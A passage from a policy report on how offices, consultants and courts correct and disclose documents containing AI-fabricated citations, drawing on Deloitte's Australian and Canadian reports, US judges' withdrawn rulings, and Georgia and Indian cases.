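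On December 1 Guildford knew that the match was false but not how it had got into the report. He could have told MPs that the force was tracing the error and couldn't yet rule out AI. That answer would still have been true on January 6. The force had 36 days between the two hearings to trace the error, which should not have been hard, because the false match was in the operational plan and the email with the Copilot result was dated September 5.

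### Announcing before the check is finished

An office has good reasons to wait for the full check before announcing an error. The allegation may be wrong, or there may be a real fault of a different kind. For example, an early notice repeating the suspicion of fabricated sources in the National Academies' report would have been false. An office that announces errors one at a time may also have to issue three or four notices, and readers may assume each one is the last.

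Waiting also causes problems, because people keep using the document. If 30 people a day download a report and the check takes two weeks, 420 people will receive a text that the office already knows is faulty. Some will quote it in their own documents, which the office will then have to trace as well.

Most of this conflict disappears if the office first confirms the one reference that the reader complained about, and then announces only that. Confirming it takes a few minutes, or perhaps a day if a librarian has to write to the journal. The hypothetical Ministry of Transport, which heard about reference 14 on September 14, could have put this notice on its report the next day:

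> **Under review: *Night Buses and Work*** (Ministry of Transport, September 15, 2026). Reference 14 in this report cites an article that does not exist. Please do not use our estimate of 4,000 jobs, which relied on it. We are checking all 120 references and will publish the result by September 28. We do not yet know how the error happened or whether other references are faulty.

The notice identifies the claim that readers should stop using, which they could not learn from "under review" alone. It gives a date, so that readers can tell a slow review from an abandoned one. In the last sentence, the ministry avoids saying anything it might have to take back. A statement that the error was confined to one footnote would have been wrong, since the check later found six more faulty references.

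Some complaints take longer to confirm, such as a complaint that a real study does not support the sentence citing it. The office can usually take a few days to read the study before it announces anything. It should post a notice sooner if people are about to make a decision they can't easily reverse. A funding agency whose applications close on Friday should tell applicants on Wednesday that it is examining a complaint about one of its conditions, and extend the deadline if necessary. If the complaint is wrong, the agency can report that in the same place.

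Adapted to government documents, the Academies' timetable might look like this:

| Time since the warning | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 1 working day | Saves the published version and looks up the reported reference |
| 2 working days | Posts a holding notice if the reference is false |
| 4 weeks | Publishes a corrected version or withdraws the document, and says which passages AI worked on, or that it doesn't know |
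| 12 weeks | Explains how the error got in, or gives the reason for the delay and a new date |
| End of any disciplinary inquiry | Adds whatever the inquiry found about the cause |

Four weeks allows time to check the text and repair it. A very long report may need more, but a reference check, unlike an inquiry into someone's conduct, can be shortened by adding staff. An office with no time for the full check can still post the holding notice.

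### The temptation to correct silently

Officials may fear that any notice, especially one that mentions AI, will damage trust in the office more than the error itself. A silent correction does no damage if nobody notices it, but if somebody does, the office has to answer for both the error and the concealment.

Suppose that an open admission lowers public trust by $a$ points, that exposure of a silent correction lowers it by $e$ points, and that the chance of exposure is $p$. Silence then costs $p \times e$ points on average, so it preserves more trust than admission only if

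$$p < \frac{a}{e}$$

In a hypothetical case where admitting an error lowers trust by 5 points and being exposed lowers it by 20, silence loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If exposure lowers trust by just 8 points, that threshold rises to 62.5%. An experiment on trust would therefore have to measure both losses. Comparing readers who see a correction notice with readers who see nothing measures only the loss from admission. The experiment also needs a third group, who learn from a journalist that the office changed the text without telling anyone. An experiment on disclosing AI use needs a similar third group, because an agency's undisclosed use of a chatbot may also come out later.

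A silent correction is likely to be exposed once a reader has complained, because that reader has a copy of the old text and a reason to compare it with the new one, as NOTUS did with the MAHA report. Exposure is much less likely when a member of staff finds the error and nobody outside has noticed. Silence might then preserve more trust, and an argument from reputation alone would favour it. The better reason to publish a notice is that someone may be relying on the false claim and needs to know it is false, whether or not the office would get caught.

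The West Midlands case is weak evidence about how much harm an admission does. The force admitted the false match on the day MPs raised it, rather than correcting its report silently, but then twice gave a wrong account of the cause. No one can say how much of the damage came from the denials about AI, because Cooke also found confirmation bias, poor records and a failure to consult local Jewish representatives in time. However, Kohler told the Commons about both denials before welcoming the truth, so the wrong explanation had clearly become a separate grievance.

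Agencies may also be able to make admitting errors less damaging by doing it routinely. Jamieson (2025), in *Improving the Correction and Retraction Process and Communication about It*, a presentation to the Academies' committee, counted 38,991 retractions, corrections and similar notices in Retraction Watch's database over ten years, or more than ten a day, so a reader who sees a journal's correction has probably seen others. But readers may reasonably take a ministry's first correction notice for a scandal, and the ministry can change that only by publishing notices for its smaller errors too.

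## Reports written by consultants and outside experts

The consultant or outside panel that wrote a document usually holds the drafts and chat logs. The government office that published it can't find out on its own how an error got in, and the people who could explain the error may have to return their fee if they do.

Whoever wrote the report should check it first, because they have the records. The issuing office should also check it, since a firm with money at stake has a reason to call the errors minor. A department that commissioned an independent review of its own work shouldn't rewrite the findings, because readers couldn't tell a correction from censorship. The author should make the changes, and the department should decide whether the result is fit to publish. If the author refuses, the department can publish its objections or withdraw the report. The firm should pay for the corrections.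 The correction notice should name the firm but come from the office, because the office presented the report to the public as reliable.

### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025, and the department published it. Deloitte found "substantial issues" and could not assure the government that the system complied with the law, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from The Greens, an Australian political party.

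Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that its staff looked at the footnotes before publication and on July 1 sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes. Checking links did not expose the invented books and articles because those citations had no links.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Newsday (2025). On August 22 a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four works. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The third, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, also appeared to be fabricated. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. The journalist added that Carney's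 argument went against the recommendation it was cited to support. Deloitte disputed that reading.

That afternoon Deloitte sent the department a draft press statement claiming that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles "did not fully match" their sources, although the report had cited a book that does not exist. A department official declined to approve the statement. That evening Deloitte wrote that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and enclosed replacements.

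Such a list can prove little, as Deloitte's replacements show. Deloitte had cited one of the nonexistent Crawford books six times, each time with page numbers, and now proposed replacing all six citations with the same co-written book chapter, without page numbers. It proposed replacing Adams's supposed article on social security and personal responsibility with a real Adams article on the structure of the information commissioner's office and a general article on regulation. The new citations kept the authors' names, but a reader could not tell which passage supported which claim.

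Five days later the journalist found an invented quotation in the body of the report, although Deloitte had said the errors were confined to the references. Deloitte had credited a "Justice Davis" with two sentences on the burden of proof in the case of Deanna Amato, who had challenged an automated welfare debt. The judge's name is Davies, and the court orders contain neither the sentences nor the paragraphs 25 and 26 that Deloitte cited for them. The case number in the report belonged to an unrelated migration case.

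The department then checked the references itself and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required". It could not find several more works, and it caught two authors whose first names Deloitte had swapped. But it also passed two footnotes that describe what appears to be the same work by Rik van Berkel, once as a book chapter and once as a journal article. Another footnote it passed had a web address ending in "dewr.gov.au+2", repeated three times. This ending looks like the source labels ChatGPT attaches to answers from a web search. The page may be real, but the ending was a reason to check everything around it closely.

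### The letter to the finance department

Deloitte gave its fullest explanation to a different part of government, in a confidential letter of September 2 that the Department of Finance later released. The letter described three uses of AI, of which the employment department had agreed to one, a ChatGPT-based tool that analysed the system's computer code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format" citations. Deloitte admitted that these tools had caused citation errors that its reviewers missed.

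The team gave the tools a source list and draft citations, and asked them to "complete" the citations in a set style. If a draft entry lacked a title or page number, this request could lead the model to fill the gap with something plausible. Deloitte's account of the court case is easier to test. If the false quotation was not in the longer summary, the model probably added it while shortening the text. If it was, the error came from an earlier stage that Deloitte had not explained.

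Deloitte also told the finance department that it had informed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations of what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, denied this in a letter dated September 8, which the department has released. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned that AI was to blame. Deloitte's letter of August 22 supports this account, because in it Deloitte admitted the errors without mentioning AI.

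Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct its statement to the finance department, provide a publishable account of its corrections, and repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 (rounded to A$98,000 in the press). Rishniw argued that this payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) puts the contract at A$439,000, while the Greens and Newsday give A$440,000. Deloitte repaid about 22% of either figure.

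### A disclosure about the wrong tool

Deloitte sent the revised report on September 26, 2025, 35 days after the journalist's first questions. The department published it on Friday, October 3. The two dates probably explain why some accounts date the new version to September and others to October.

In its covering letter, Deloitte listed corrected references, a revised summary of the Amato case, and "grammatical and structural edits". It had also added a disclosure of AI use to the methodology. The disclosure covered the tool that the department had approved for analysing code, which Accounting Times identifies as based on GPT-4o. Deloitte's list of changes did not mention disclosing the AI tools used for the citations and the court case. A reader of the new methodology could easily attribute the errors to the wrong tool.

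Two minutes after the covering letter, Deloitte emailed the department marked-up copies showing every revision, under a subject line that began "Not for distribution". The department therefore had almost exactly the change log that readers needed.

Karp, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that Deloitte's revised version contained new citation errors, and that two academics whose work it cited doubted that the work was relevant. Deloitte may have replaced fabricated citations with unsupported ones, as US officials did in parts of the MAHA report.

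The firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department in a letter on October 14. In it, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", but did not mention AI. By December the responsible partner was leaving, and officials told senators they might seek further repayments, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

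### Western Australia's report on university mergers

A year later the government of Western Australia had a similar problem with a Deloitte report, although this one disclosed that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The firm had charged A$166,000 to study the costs and benefits of merging three universities in Perth. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, critics began pointing out invented references in October 2026, starting with a post on Reddit.

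Deloitte described these errors as minor, and the government told the firm to correct and reissue the report. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with finding the errors. *The Guardian* then found wrong sums in the appendix. Two costs of merging Curtin University with the University of Western Australia added up to A$659 million, but the report gave the total as A$399 million. Nobody has shown that AI caused this mistake, which a person could also have made.

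The government responded by asking for a quick refund and said it "had been told" that the errors did not affect the modelling or findings. That assurance is not enough evidence when a cost-benefit study contains a discrepancy of A$260 million. The model may use the correct total, with the wrong one appearing only in the appendix. The government could check this by having someone outside Deloitte rerun the calculation.

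The case also shows that a general disclosure achieves little. Deloitte had told readers that AI helped with research, but the invented references were still published. A disclosure is useful if it identifies the AI-assisted parts and the client then checks them.

### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published two reports with fabricated citations in 2025, one by Deloitte and the other by a panel led by academics.

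Deloitte's report, released in May, was a plan for dealing with shortages of nurses and doctors. It cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. *The Independent*, a local news site, found the false citations. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes several fake studies that carried real researchers' names. One citation named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as a co-author of a paper that does not exist.

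Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations. The statement confirms that AI was used, but correcting the citations may not be enough. If a consultant took a claim from the chatbot's description of a fake study, the error is in the text as well as in the footnote.

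The province still had the report on its website when Paoli's story appeared in late November, and Deloitte, rather than the province, announced the corrections. The province could at least have put a temporary warning on the page. It did not need Deloitte's permission to tell hospitals and unions which studies were false, or Deloitte's help to confirm that the studies were missing from the journals.

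Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities, came out in August 2025. Two education professors from Memorial University led the work. CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, reported that at least 15 of the accord's citations were to works that do not exist. One was for a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly from the National Film Board. The same citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide as an invented example of how to cite a film.

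A language model could have reproduced that example from its training data, but a person could also have copied it from the guide while formatting the references, so AI use in the Accord is suspected but not established. The suspicion attracted more attention because the Accord recommends teaching students to use AI ethically.

The education department acknowledged a "small number of potential errors" and said it would update the online version. One of the chairs told CBC that she was checking the references. The chairs knew the drafts best, but as with Deloitte, someone else should have confirmed the result of the check, because an academic author may have a reputation to protect even without a fee. The department also had to work out whether any recommendation relied on the missing works.

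### KPMG's withdrawal of its own report

KPMG withdrew one of its own reports in June 2026 after organisations named in it disputed what it said about them. Because KPMG had both written and published the report, it did not need a client's consent or have to interpret a contract. A government that has published a consultant's report can act just as quickly if it keeps the right to remove it without the consultant's agreement.

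The complaints were also of a different kind, because an organisation can recognise a false account of its own work without searching a library catalogue, and it has a strong reason to object. Before publication, a government office can send each organisation the passages about it. This would catch false case studies that a reference check can miss, but not an invented journal article, whose supposed author may never see the report.

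### Contract terms on AI and sources

The Australian contract gave the department some protection. It tied the last payment to the report's quality, which gave the department grounds to demand money back, and it required Deloitte to get consent before using AI to analyse code. But the errors came from tasks that the consultants treated as formatting.

Deloitte's wider agreement also had a clause on "significant events". Deloitte told the finance department that neither the report nor the press coverage counted as one, because they could not have a "material adverse impact" on the matters the clause listed. Suppliers have an interest in reading such a clause narrowly. A contract could avoid the argument by listing invented sources and quotations as events the supplier must report.

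Governments have done the most on disclosure of AI use. Since 2024 the British Cabinet Office has offered departments optional questions that ask bidders whether they use AI in their tenders or services. ENISA's AI policy also covers its contractors. In Australia, the Greens have proposed a bill that would ban suppliers who act unethically from federal work for up to five years. Bloomberg Law reported that by December 2025 the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

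A ban is a poor tool for most citation errors, because a government will hesitate to exclude a large supplier over a few footnotes. Narrower terms are easier to enforce:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | To list each tool and the passages it worked on, formatting included, and to keep the prompts | The Australian department would have known to check the citations and the Amato summary |
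| Warranty on sources | To guarantee that every cited work exists and that a named person has read it and found support for the claim | Deloitte could not have offered one chapter for six different claims without page numbers |
| Duty to correct | To report a confirmed error within two working days, and later supply a marked-up version that the client may publish | The department could have released the marked-up copies |
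| Repayment | To return a fixed share of the fee for a breach, and pay for an independent check | The client would not have to prove what loss an invented footnote had caused |

The warranty is the most valuable of these because it applies whether a model or a person made the error. Consultants will charge for the extra reading, though, and some will cite less to reduce their risk. A shorter list of sources is worth accepting if someone has read them, but the contract should also require a source for every important factual claim. Otherwise, the supplier could meet the warranty by deleting footnotes.

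If a firm has to repay part of its fee whenever it admits an error, its staff have a reason to keep quiet about errors that nobody else has found. The contract could set a lower repayment for errors the firm reports itself, for example 5% of the fee, and a higher one for errors it knew about but did not report, for example 40%. The gap has to be large enough to make reporting worthwhile.

### Whether a refund can replace a notice

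A refund can encourage checking. Deloitte's Australian report had at least 141 footnotes. At the rates used earlier, looking up and reading 150 sources would take 62.5 hours, or A$12,500 at an assumed cost of A$200 an hour. The refund was A$97,587. If the firm considers only that sum, and assumes a full check would prevent the refund, checking pays when

$$p > \frac{12{,}500}{97{,}587} \approx 0.13$$

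where $p$ is the chance that the report contains invented sources and that someone exposes them. A firm confident that nobody reads its footnotes might put the chance lower. Bad publicity and lost contracts would make checking worthwhile at a much lower probability, though Deloitte's experience in 2025 did not prevent the errors in Western Australia.

A refund is much less useful to readers. The money goes to the government, and the amount may depend on how the contract divided the payments. The A$97,587 was the last instalment, so it did not measure how much of the report was wrong. A lawyer who had copied the false quotation from the Amato case into a submission could not tell from the refund which sentence to remove.

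Refunds attract attention, while many correction notices do not. Newsday's report opened with the repayment and then mentioned the invented court quotation, so some people probably heard about the quotation because money was involved. But a newspaper chooses the most striking errors and has no duty to list the rest. The public needed letters released by the government under freedom of information law to find out which AI tools had been used on the citations.

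A department can use the publicity from a refund by posting the notice at the report's usual address on the day it announces the refund. In Australia this would have taken very little work, because the September 2 letter already gave the cause and the marked-up copies showed the changes. The department needed only Deloitte's agreement to publish these documents, or a contract that let it publish them without asking.

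## Court rulings that contain fabrications

A fabrication in a court ruling can do more harm than the same fabrication in a consultant's report, because a ruling binds the parties at once and other judges may follow it. The parties may have to pay money, stay in prison or stop enforcing a law as a result. A ruling also has a numbered place on the *docket*, the public list of everything filed in a case, and an appeal court works from that record. A judge who changes a ruling therefore has to consider the effect on the parties, other judges and the record as well as the text.

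### A court's tools

| Tool | Who uses it | When it fits | What happens to the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of a clerical error | The judge | The document doesn't match what the judge decided | The corrected wording takes its place |
| Amended opinion | The judge | The reasons need changing, and perhaps the result | It normally stays on the docket, but the new opinion takes over |
| Withdrawal and reissue | The judge | Nobody should rely on any of the text until the judge has rewritten it | It has no effect, and the court keeps or removes it |
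| Vacatur | Usually a higher court | The ruling can't stand, but the question is still open | It stays readable but has no legal effect |
| Reversal | A higher court | The result was wrong | It stays readable, with the opposite result in force |

In US federal courts, Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges correct clerical mistakes and errors "arising from oversight or omission". If a judge awards $10,000 and a clerk types $100,000, the judge can correct the figure. An invented precedent is different because it may have been one of the reasons for the decision. Judges also have a much broader power to revise an interim order at any time before the final judgment. After a final judgment, a party has 28 days to ask the judge to alter it under Rule 59(e).

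Vacating an order and reversing it have different results for the person who appealed. If an appeal court reverses an order refusing a new trial, the defendant gets a new trial, but if it vacates the order, the defendant only gets a new decision on whether to have one.

### Judge Neals and the CorMedix opinion

Investors sued CorMedix, alleging that its executives misled them about the chances of approval for its solution to prevent catheter infections. Judge Julien Neals of the District of New Jersey denied the company's motion to dismiss the case on June 30, 2025.

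On July 22 CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent Neals a letter about errors in the opinion, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* goes through one by one. Neals had misdescribed three earlier cases:

- In *Dang v. Amarin*, according to Neals, the court had assumed that executives know about problems with their company's core products. It had in fact rejected that argument and dismissed the complaint.
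- In *Intelligroup*, executives had supposedly made misstatements by signing certifications about the company's accounts. The court had dismissed that complaint too.
- In a case against Verizon, access to internal emails had supposedly supported a finding that executives knew the truth. Neals dated the case to 2021 in New York. Lichtman thought he might have meant a 2025 decision from New Jersey, in which the judge dismissed the suit and didn't discuss internal emails.

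All three mistakes favoured the investors, as did the ruling. A chatbot asked for precedents on the investors' side could easily produce this pattern. The opinion also contained five quotations that were not in the judgments Neals credited, and two that he attributed to the defendants. In one of those two, the chief executive said that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Nobody had alleged that the chief executive said this. The error was serious because the case depended on what executives had told investors.

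A search for the cited cases would have missed most of these errors. *Dang* and *Intelligroup* are real cases, so the citations to them count as unsupported. The Verizon citation was probably both misattributed and unsupported.

The next day, Neals acknowledged the letter in a docket order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), and wrote that the opinion and order "were entered in error". He told the clerk to remove both from the docket and promised new ones, but did not describe any of the mistakes.

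Neals (2025) issued a new 60-page opinion in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* on August 19, 27 days after the withdrawal, and again refused to dismiss the case. In a footnote on page 10, Neals disclosed that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it, but did not mention false quotations or AI there. Neals cited *Dang* again in another footnote, this time for a minor point about where to quote the executives' statements.

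The unchanged result is only weak evidence that the errors made no difference, because a judge who has already announced the outcome, like an official looking for a replacement citation, knows which conclusion the new sources have to support. The new reasons may still be good, and the parties could now check them against real cases.

### The lawsuit that cited the withdrawn opinion

The first CorMedix opinion was on the docket for 23 days. In that time, investors suing Outlook Therapeutics, also in New Jersey, submitted it in their own case as "supplemental authority", a new ruling that a party sends to a judge who is already considering a motion. They wanted to show that a court had just let a similar claim go ahead. One district judge's ruling doesn't bind another, but it can be persuasive, especially within the same district.

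Outlook's lawyers checked the opinion and told the court that it contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (Today's General Counsel). The investors then stopped relying on it. Lichtman wrote to Neals that the parties in the Outlook case had already raised "these and related issues", so the errors may well have been found there first.

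Neals later wrote that his quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". That is probably true of the Outlook case, but only because the other side had read the cited judgments. Someone without a lawyer might have accepted the opinion. Neals's docket order would not have alerted the Outlook judge either. A court that withdraws a ruling can search a legal database for cases in which parties have cited it and send a notice to each.

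### Judge Wingate's restraining order

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. He issued a temporary restraining order, which stops a measure briefly while the court considers a longer pause.

Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. It relied on four people's declarations (written testimony), which were not in the record. According to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, Wingate also cited harm at three state universities, although the plaintiffs had never alleged it. No evidence supported his statement that lecturers at Jackson State University "have been instructed not to discuss gender theory".

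*Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (Corder, 2025) reported that both sides noticed the errors. After consulting the plaintiffs, the state attorney general's office asked Wingate on July 22 to clarify or correct the order. Although the plaintiffs had won, they also had a reason to want a correction, since a restraining order based on nonexistent testimony is easy to attack on appeal.

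Wingate granted the request on July 23 in a short docket entry that ended "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW." The court took down the first order and replaced it with one that had a filing stamp of July 20 but a signature dated July 22. The new order did not mention the first and was not labeled "corrected," as Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later pointed out.

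On July 28 the attorney general's office asked the court to put both versions of the order on the docket and explain the errors. Journalists had already quoted the false passages. The office argued that nobody could easily clear up the confusion with the first order gone.

Wingate refused on August 1. "No further explanation is warranted," he wrote, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He called the errors clerical and relied on Rule 60(a) and his inherent power to correct mistakes. He added that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order itself. *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he also reasoned that nothing required a court to preserve an opinion it had corrected, and that the request for an explanation went beyond Rule 60.

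### Whether the errors were clerical

Wingate later explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm "the accuracy of certain information", rather than an error in the main legal reasoning. That definition would cover almost any AI fabrication, because someone has nearly always failed to confirm it. The distinction also fits this order poorly, because courts grant restraining orders partly to prevent harm, and some of the false material was evidence of harm.

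If a judge has approved a sound final version and staff post an old draft by mistake, the staff have made a filing error. Both judges say that an early draft reached the docket before review, but the dates suggest that neither had a finished version to post. Wingate signed the replacement two days after the first order, and Neals took almost four weeks.

Wingate could have avoided the argument over whether the errors were clerical, because a restraining order is an interim order and he had the power to revise it either way. Calling the errors clerical mattered mainly because it made an explanation seem unnecessary.

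Grassley compared Wingate's case with another in the same court, in which a lawyer had filed a brief citing nonexistent authorities. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered that lawyer to explain under oath how the errors had occurred and how they would be prevented in future. Wingate had explained neither to the parties in his own case.

### The October letters

Grassley (2025) wrote to Wingate on October 6 with nine questions, including whether anyone had used AI and why the new order did not mention the old one. He also wrote to Neals. Both judges replied through Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts. The public learned what had happened about three months after the withdrawals.

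Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the CorMedix opinion without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff only in person. He has since put the ban in writing.

According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk in the Mississippi case used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public documents from the docket. Wingate did not say whether his chambers had allowed this. A second clerk must now review every draft independently, and staff print all cited cases and attach them to the final version.

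These admissions show that people in both chambers used AI, but not which errors it caused. Grassley had asked Wingate to explain each misstatement. Wingate gave one general cause, "a lapse in human oversight", so nobody outside his chambers knows how four nonexistent declarations got into a summary of real documents.

The two letters also share several sentences almost word for word, including "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Both may be accurate, but readers should be wary of treating them as independently written accounts. Wingate's letter also twice misstates the case number as 21-cv-417, although the case dates from 2025 and its number begins with 25.

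### Removing the first text or keeping it

Both judges said they took the faulty text down so that no one, particularly people without lawyers, would think they could cite it. They also argued that they had been open about the change because the docket recorded it. Neals had noted the removal, and Wingate's staff had updated the original entry to show that a new order had replaced it. The clerk's office in each court keeps a copy of the removed text under its record-keeping rules.

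The attorney general's office wanted the first order restored so that the docket would be accurate and complete. Grassley also asked for both original rulings to be restored, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The parties have a practical interest too, because a state that was under a restraining order for three days may need to show what the order contained during that time.

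As with reports, it is better to keep the text and put a warning on every page, which would also tell people without lawyers not to cite the ruling. The Mississippi order is still available despite its removal. Corder's article linked to a copy, and the order remains on the docket as an exhibit to a later motion. Anyone who opens that exhibit sees the false testimony with no warning from the court on the page.

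A court could post an entry like this one, for an invented eviction case:

> **Order of May 4 withdrawn** (May 12, 2026). The court withdraws this order because it cites two judgments that do not exist and quotes a witness who did not testify. Please do not cite it. A law clerk used an AI chatbot to draft it. The order stays on the docket with "withdrawn" on every page. The landlord may not evict the tenant until the court has issued a new order. Both parties may comment by May 19. The clerk will notify any court in which a party has cited this order.

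### Quiet changes at the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court silently corrected its opinions long before chatbots existed. It posts each opinion online on the day of the decision, but the final text appears in a bound volume years later, and the justices can edit it in the meantime. For many years they did not tell the public which words had changed, as the Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus documented in 2014.

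That spring Justice Antonin Scalia wrongly wrote in a dissent about air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency had asked the court in an earlier case to let it consider costs. Industry had made that argument, and the agency had opposed it. Scalia himself had written the court's opinion in that case. The court replaced the passage on its website without a notice. The error resembles those in the CorMedix opinion because Scalia misstated what had happened in a real case.

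In October 2015 the Supreme Court began marking edits to its opinions. It now highlights changed passages in opinions on its website and dates each change, and readers can move the cursor over a passage to see the old wording next to the new. Lower courts could copy this for small corrections. It would suit Wingate's order less well, because readers would have to piece together the original from dozens of highlights. Still, the Supreme Court's practice shows that readers can cope with seeing both versions. Wingate wrote that no policy required him to mark an opinion as corrected.

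### Orders that lawyers drafted in Georgia

In many US state courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it. A fabrication can then pass from a lawyer's brief into a ruling without anyone at the court using AI.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court relied on two cases that don't exist when it refused to reopen a divorce. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, who obtained the divorce after giving notice only by publication. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two nonexistent cases earlier and appears to have drafted the court's order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) describes this as the first such ruling that its author, a law professor,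 had seen.

Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch did not respond to the point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were to invented or irrelevant cases. One invented case supported a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees.

The Court of Appeals had no transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, it would normally presume that the trial judge had followed the law, and the appeal would fail. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), decided on June 30, 2025, held that the two fictitious cases had rebutted this presumption. The judges could not carry out a "meaningful review" of an order with no real legal basis, so they vacated it and ordered a new hearing. They also fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. They did not decide whether Shahid was right about the divorce.

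The court suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order. One of its arguments that AI was used is weak. In a footnote, it compared Lynch's share of bad citations with an error rate of at least 75% that Stanford researchers had measured in older models. That rate applied to questions about a court's core ruling, not to citations in a brief.

A much more serious case reached the Georgia Supreme Court in 2026. Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and the trial court had denied her a new trial. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DA’s office given 10 days to explain made-up case law* (2026) reported that at a hearing in March, the justices questioned the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, about nonexistent cases cited in the order denying the new trial. Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in the draft order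 she submitted, which someone had since revised. Within two weeks she admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI to draft the state's briefs and the proposed order, and had not checked the citations.

Leslie asked to have the false citations struck out. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*, she argued that this would not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling". Officials had defended the MAHA report and South Africa's draft policy in the same way.

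In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, decided on May 5, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order rather than accept a deletion. It told the trial court to write a new order, which neither side's lawyers may draft, and suspended Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court for six months. Payne's conviction stands for now, but her request for a new trial is open again.

The justices also rechecked Leslie's list of errors. Besides the nine cases the court had asked about, she had listed 12 that she said were real but irrelevant. One of the 12 doesn't appear to exist, and the court found at least one more bad citation that she had left out. Both were in the trial court's order, which therefore had at least 11 faulty citations. Deloitte's first corrections in Australia also missed some of its errors.

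A judge can reduce this risk before signing an order. Eleven days after the *Shahid* decision, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025) set rules for AI use in briefs and proposed orders in one Fulton County judge's division. The justices in *Payne* urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them. The final check belongs with the judge, who is responsible for any order they sign.

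### Recalled and cancelled rulings in India

In India, some false precedents appear to have come from tribunals' own research. On December 30, 2024, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal ruled against Buckeye Trust, relying on four judgments. *Phantom Precedents* (Dhankar, 2025) describes two of them as completely fabricated. A third had an invented name and another case's reference, and the fourth was real but irrelevant.

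The tribunal recalled the whole order eight days later, cancelling its own decision and scheduling a new hearing. It gave "certain inadvertent errors" as the reason and removed the order from public view. It did not mention invented cases or AI, so AI use is suspected but not established.

Dhankar argues that the recall was unlawful. The tribunal acted under section 254(2) of the Income Tax Act, which lets it rectify a mistake apparent from the record. India's Supreme Court has held that this does not include rehearing a case on its merits. But according to ICAI's *Legal Decision Updates* (2026), the tribunal's Delhi bench recalled another order under the same section in February 2026 because the order had overlooked binding precedents. The bench relied on an older Supreme Court decision that such an oversight counts as an apparent mistake. If overlooking a real precedent justifies a recall,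 relying on an invented one probably should too, though the two Supreme Court decisions are hard to reconcile.

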